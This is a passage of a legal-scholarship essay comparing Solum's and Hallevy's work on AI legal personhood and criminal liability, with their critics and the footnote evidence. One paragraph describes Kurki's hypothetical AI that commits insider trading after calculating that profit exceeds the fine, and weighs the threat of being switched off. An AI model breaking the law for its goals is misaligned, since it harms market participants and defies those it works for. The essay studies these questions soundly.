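Both authors use corporations to show that a defendant need not be human. Hallevy recalls that for centuries lawyers followed a maxim that a company could not commit a crime. An English court departed from it in 1635, and later legal doctrine allowed both elements of a crime to be attributed to a corporation, even though it has no soul. He sees "no substantive legal difference" between convicting corporations and convicting AIs.

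Solum is more cautious than Hallevy. He compares an AI's owners and programmers to a corporation's stockholders and directors, and he notes that corporations face criminal liability even though it is far from certain that they can deserve punishment. Punishing a corporation punishes its owners, and he thinks the same might be true of an AI. Solum uses corporations to show that the problem of punishing something that may not deserve it is not unique to AI, while Hallevy treats the problem as one that corporate criminal law has already solved.

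When a company commits fraud, someone in it usually knew, and the court can attribute that person's knowledge to the company. When an AI acts alone, there may be no such person, which weakens the comparison between the two. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, partly answer this problem with a closer comparison. They point out that a corporation can face charges when its defective procedures cause serious harm, even if the harm is difficult to trace to any one person's wrongdoing.

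Solum and Hallevy both separate legal status from being human, and both care more about what an AI can do than what it is made of. But Solum also asks what a legal concept is for, as he does when he argues that an AI could be the real trustee. For guilt, that would mean asking what a conviction is supposed to achieve, which Hallevy mostly leaves until after the AI is guilty. Hallevy also gives a firm answer about guilt, while Solum is mainly interested in rights and leaves the hardest questions open.

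### From guilt to punishment

Abbott and Sarch, who call Hallevy perhaps the best-known defender of punishing AI, argue that even if an AI satisfied both elements of a crime, punishing it would need a separate justification. They say the benefits of punishment must outweigh its drawbacks, it must not exceed what the offender deserves, and there must be no better alternative.

They test this on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which an AI does something that would be criminal for a person and no identifiable human is criminally at fault. For example, two expert programmers might each write code for a self-driving car, and the two pieces interact so that the car deliberately drives into people wearing striped shirts. If neither programmer could reasonably have foreseen this, neither was even negligent, so Hallevy could convict only the car.

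Abbott and Sarch agree with Hallevy that punishing AI would not be absurd. They think it could help to deter crime and express society's condemnation, without necessarily violating the limits that desert places on punishment. But they conclude that it is not justified, because it could confuse people about what guilt means, harm innocent people connected with the AI and gradually expand AI rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with more civil liability.

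Hallevy defends convicting AIs by arguing that if the purpose of criminal law is social control, the law has to cover every kind of entity that can threaten social order. But a regulator could take the self-driving car off the road, and the victims could sue its manufacturer. His article does not compare convicting the AI with these alternatives, so it does not show that conviction is necessary.

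It is also doubtful that his converted penalties are punishments. Abbott and Sarch roughly follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who said that punishment must involve pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". Hallevy could reply that deletion would be very unpleasant for a human. But if deletion is not unpleasant for the software, it is hard to distinguish from scrapping a dangerous machine.

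Abbott and Sarch leave out conscious, morally responsible machines, which they regard as science fiction, so their conclusion does not cover the AI in Solum's freedom suit. If that AI had the mental life that would entitle it to rights, it might also be able to deserve punishment.

Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, supports criminal liability only for robots that can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate their reasons, which is more than Hallevy requires. She argues that calling such a robot a criminal can express condemnation of what it did and ease the emotional harm to its victims, and might help identify people who were at fault. The autopilot that kills its pilot might satisfy Hallevy's two elements, but it would fail Hu's test if it could not make a moral decision or explain one. Hu also defends a less human-centred idea of moral agency, which puts her closer to Solum than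 to Hallevy, who dispenses with moral agency.

Hallevy's best reply is in the preface to his later book, *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015). He concedes that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, but says that unless the basic definitions of criminal law change, "this odd and weird consequence is inevitable". This makes his claim more modest, since he is describing what the existing definitions imply. He can fairly ask critics who simply find the idea absurd which definition they would change.

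However, the consequence is not inevitable, because a defendant must first be something the law recognises as capable of owing duties. Corporations already had that status when courts began to convict them. Solum asks whether AIs should have it, and checking the elements of a crime does not answer that question. Idaho and Utah bar courts from recognising an AI as a legal person, so they seem to have ruled out convicting one, even though they did not change the definition of intent or knowledge.

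Recent writers also doubt that the old definitions fit. Schultz (2025), in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that autonomous systems destabilise liability doctrines based on human intent and voluntary action. *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy’s Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence* calls the three models novel but finds they are not enough to settle questions about AI culpability.

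*AI Systems and Criminal Liability* discusses two other approaches. Under the doctrine of permissible risk, people are not guilty if they only took risks that the law allows. The other approach is to create new endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a danger even if nobody is hurt. The two programmers of the self-driving car could not have foreseen what it would do, so they would probably not be convicted under either approach. But an endangerment offence could apply to a company that kept the cars on the road after the first collision.

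## How Hallevy cites Solum, and how others cite the two together

Solum wrote about guilty machines and how to punish them eighteen years before Hallevy published his three models, which is one reason to call him Hallevy's precursor. "Precursor" could mean only that Solum wrote earlier, or also that he asked the same questions or that Hallevy took ideas from him. Comparing the texts shows how far the questions match. Influence is harder to establish, and the best evidence for it is in Hallevy's footnotes.

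### Who wrote first

In a footnote, Solum credits Christopher Stone with raising the subject first, in 1972, and with discussing the criminal liability of AIs in his 1987 book. Solum cites only seven pages of the book, so Stone probably did not develop anything there as detailed as Hallevy's models. But judged by date alone, Stone has a better claim than Solum to be Hallevy's precursor.

### Two different questions

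Solum's essay begins, "Could an artificial intelligence become a legal person?" Hallevy asks in the abstract of his 2010 article whether the growing intelligence of AIs subjects them to "legal social control as any other legal entity". The words "any other" suggest that an AI is already a legal entity, which Solum treated as an open question.

Solum's and Hallevy's questions overlap more on guilt, punishment and the comparison with corporations, but Solum discusses crime only when testing objections to an AI trustee or to AI rights.

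In *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a Canadian review of *When Robots Kill*, Charney similarly writes that others had raised Hallevy's issues many years earlier, but that Hallevy was the first to set out how the current framework of criminal law could apply to AI.

Charney also complains that Hallevy never clearly states the minimum abilities an AI needs before it can be guilty. Hallevy calls the AIs that qualify "strong AI" and leaves readers to piece together what that means. Solum was more careful with trustees, and said what an AI would have to be able to do before it could take on any trust. Hallevy could have done the same for defendants.

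### Hallevy's four notes

In the authorised Turkish translation of the 2010 article, Hallevy cites Solum in four of the 230 notes. The translator added some notes, so the numbers in the English original are probably lower.

| Note in the translation | What Hallevy cites Solum for | Page of Solum's essay |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | AIs are not subject to the law | No specific page |
| 73 | The AI as an innocent agent | No specific page |
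| 86 | Liability based on using the AI as an instrument | 1237 |
| 230 | AIs have no soul | 1262 |

In note 21, Hallevy cites Solum's essay for the remark that people fear AIs mostly because the law does not apply to them. He makes the same remark in almost the same words in *I, Robot- I, Criminal*. Solum's essay is a reasonable source for the claim about the law, since he wrote that legal personhood for AIs was still only a theoretical question, but it is not evidence of what people fear. In the next note, Hallevy suggests that Hollywood may have made people more anxious, and gives *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Matrix* films as examples.

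Hallevy cites Solum's whole essay for the idea of the innocent agent. Solum comes closest to it in a footnote about a brain implant that lets someone else control a person's actions. Hallevy hardly needed the citation, because the doctrine is much older than either author. In his other notes on innocent agents, he cites court cases, going back to 1814, about people who used a child or a mentally ill person to commit a crime.

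The reference to page 1237 is odder. There, Solum explains the Chinese Room and Searle's conclusion that programs lack intentionality. This can support one point Hallevy needs, that the machine has no guilty mind, but not the other, that the law should treat the person who used the machine as the one who committed the crime, because the page doesn't mention crime. Solum also reports Searle's opinion without adopting it.

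The page causes another problem for Hallevy, because Searle's argument applies to every program, however sophisticated. If it shows that the robot that burns down the factory is innocent, it shows the same about the AIs Hallevy wants to convict under direct liability. Hallevy separates the two cases by ability, saying that the innocent agent model suits older AIs, or newer ones whose advanced abilities the criminal did not use. Searle's argument rules out that distinction. Hallevy may have wanted only a general reference for the idea that a computer is an instrument, but he could have found one without this problem.

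Hallevy says that under this model an AI is legally no different from a screwdriver or a dog. But courts need the doctrine of innocent agency only when somebody else, such as a child, did the act, and a burglar who opens a window with a screwdriver has opened it himself. Solum asked something close to whether an AI is more like the screwdriver or the child, and that question would have been more useful to Hallevy here. Mejia (2025) separates tools from innocent agents, discussing "AI as a Tool or Product" and then "AI as an Innocent Agent sans Legal Personhood", and finds that neither traditional framework is enough.

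The last note comes at the end of the article, where Hallevy compares AIs with corporations. He says that corporations have neither body nor soul, that AIs have no soul and some have no body, and that the law should therefore treat the two alike. For corporations he cites *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*, a 1981 article by John Coffee on corporate punishment, and for AIs he cites Solum.

Solum considers the claim that AIs have no soul as an objection to giving them constitutional rights. He does not assert it himself, and he argues that a court should not decide the case on that ground. Still, Hallevy's use of the essay comes closest to its argument here, since both think the law doesn't need an answer about souls, though Hallevy already had that point from the history of corporations.

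### The missing citation

Hallevy does not cite Solum in his account of direct liability, the part of his theory that makes an AI guilty. In the first note of that account, number 119 in the translation, he cites four other works for comparison: Sam Lehman-Wilzig's "Frankenstein Unbound: Towards a Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence" (1981), articles by Steven Frank and Marguerite Gerstner on liability and AI software, and an article by Richard Susskind on computer systems that reason about law.

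For the elements of a crime, Hallevy relies mainly on an American casebook by Joshua Dressler, which he cites repeatedly. For the definition of knowledge, he cites two nineteenth-century writers on the mind, William James and Hermann von Helmholtz. He cites Daniel Dennett, among others, for the claim that the way an AI analyses data is not very different from human understanding. Solum had imagined Dennett testifying against Searle in the freedom suit. Hallevy thus uses Dennett to support finding the machine guilty, but cites a page about Searle's argument to support finding it innocent, and does not try to reconcile the two.

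Stone's name is also missing from the notes. Solum's footnote about him, within the first four pages of the essay, explicitly mentions the criminal liability of AIs, so anyone who consulted Solum on that subject would have had good reason to look up Stone's book. Hallevy may have done so without citing it, but the simpler explanation is that he used Solum's essay as a general reference on AI and the law.

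In the preface to his 2015 book, Hallevy traces the project to articles he published in the United States and Australia in 2010, hoping to open an academic discussion. He says that dozens of comments on them led him to write *When Robots Kill*, which he limited to physical robots that commit homicide, and that further comments led him to extend the theory to all kinds of AI and all offences. He names no forerunner, but this proves little because prefaces do not usually review the literature.

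The evidence that Solum directly influenced Hallevy's main idea is weak, though footnotes cannot rule out an influence that Hallevy forgot or did not mention. The similarities have another plausible explanation. Both men were lawyers who knew that courts convict corporations, and that knowledge could lead either of them to ask whether a machine could be convicted too and how to punish something that has no body.

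### How Kurki uses the two

Later writers who cite both Solum and Hallevy do not always compare them. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, cites them for different purposes. The chapter divides the debate into three parts: whether AIs have value of their own, whether they can be legally responsible, and whether they can buy, sell and make contracts. Kurki cites Hallevy's *When Robots Kill* in a note on responsibility. He cites Solum in a note on the many writers who take a pragmatic approach, along with Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote a book on the law of autonomous agents. On this approach, it does not matter whether an AI really thinks if people can rely on it to keep a contract.

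That fairly describes Solum's trustee scenario but not the freedom suit, where he thought the AI's mental life mattered. The freedom suit is relevant to Kurki's discussion of whether AIs have value of their own, but Kurki does not cite Solum there.

Kurki also cites Solum when discussing responsibility. If an AI broke the law because it was mistaken about what the law was, someone would have to compensate the victims. Kurki credits Solum with the suggestion that the AI could buy insurance. Solum was writing about a careless trustee, but the suggestion works just as well here for compensation, though it doesn't help decide whether to punish the AI.

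On punishment, Kurki goes further than Solum or Hallevy. Kurki imagines an AI that takes up insider trading after calculating that the likely profit exceeds the likely fine. The threat of being disabled could deter such an AI even if it had no interest in its own survival, because it would see that it could not achieve its goals once switched off. This is a better case for punishing a program than Hallevy's, because it explains why a threat would work.

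Kurki cites Hallevy's 2010 article as one of many works that mention the death in the Japanese motorcycle factory, but does not repeat Hallevy's story about a threat. In Kurki's version, the worker had failed to shut the robot down properly.

### How Chesterman uses the two

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, distinguishes two possible reasons for making an AI a legal person. One is practical, such as having someone to blame when things go wrong. The other is that the AI is so much like a human being that it deserves the status. Chesterman thinks the debate often blurs the two, and sees a sign of this in writers' repeated references to the Turing Test, "from Lawrence Solum's seminal 1992 article onwards".

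Solum was clearer about the difference than this suggests, since he accepted the test for a trustee but not for the freedom suit.

Chesterman cites Hallevy and Hu as examples of the few writers who want procedures for trying robot criminals and punishing them by reprogramming or, in extreme cases, destruction. Hallevy's 2010 article includes deletion as a punishment but not reprogramming. His 2015 book may fit this description better, since Chesterman also cites it for a comparison between rehabilitation and machine learning. Solum had suggested in 1992 that courts might sentence AIs to reprogramming, but Chesterman does not credit him with the idea.

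Chesterman accepts Hallevy's legal reasoning only if the law has already made an AI a legal person comparable to a corporation. In that case, he sees little reason to doubt that a prosecutor could charge it, as long as both elements of the crime were present. On this view, Solum's question of whether an AI can be a legal person has to be answered before Hallevy's question of whether it can be criminally liable.

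Chesterman argues that most legal systems could make AIs legal persons, but that the arguments so far do not show that they should. A government can recall a dangerous product or revoke a licence without a criminal conviction. Chesterman also doubts that fines would deter an AI unless it was programmed to seek economic gain without regard for the criminal law itself. Kurki's insider trader is an AI of that kind, so the two do not really disagree about when deterrence could work, but Chesterman thinks there are better ways to control such a machine.

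### Did Hallevy have a view on rights?

In discussing whether chimpanzees and AIs might deserve to be legal persons because of what they are, Chesterman says Hallevy argued that animals are emotionally closer to humans than AIs are, but that an AI's rationality "provides the basis for personhood". A reader could wrongly conclude that Hallevy thought rational machines had a claim to rights, like the AI in Solum's freedom suit.

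The page Chesterman cites is in the section "Modern Analogies of Liability" of Hallevy's 2015 book. In the 2010 article, too, Hallevy treats an AI's ability to process information as a basis for guilt, and he does not argue that an AI deserves anything. Chesterman adds much the same qualification. He says Hallevy may be right about the mental element of an offence, but that it is a crime to torture a chimpanzee and not a computer.

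Hallevy did give an opinion about rights in an email quoted in Hot Air's *When robots break the law* (2015). He explains that corporations are subject to criminal liability and that having "certain basic rights" is part of the "deal". They can sue people, other corporations and even their own shareholders. If we think of AIs in the same way, he writes, "we would not see a significant difference".

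This differs greatly from Solum's freedom suit, in which nobody has accused the AI of a crime. The history of corporations does not support the idea of a deal very well either. By Hallevy's account, corporations in their modern form had existed since the fourteenth century, long before the English ruling of 1635. They presumably owned property and went to court in the meantime. Criminal liability also does not always bring rights. Kurki points out that the law can impose duties without granting the rights of a legal person, as it did in the American South before the Civil War, when courts held slaves responsible for their crimes.
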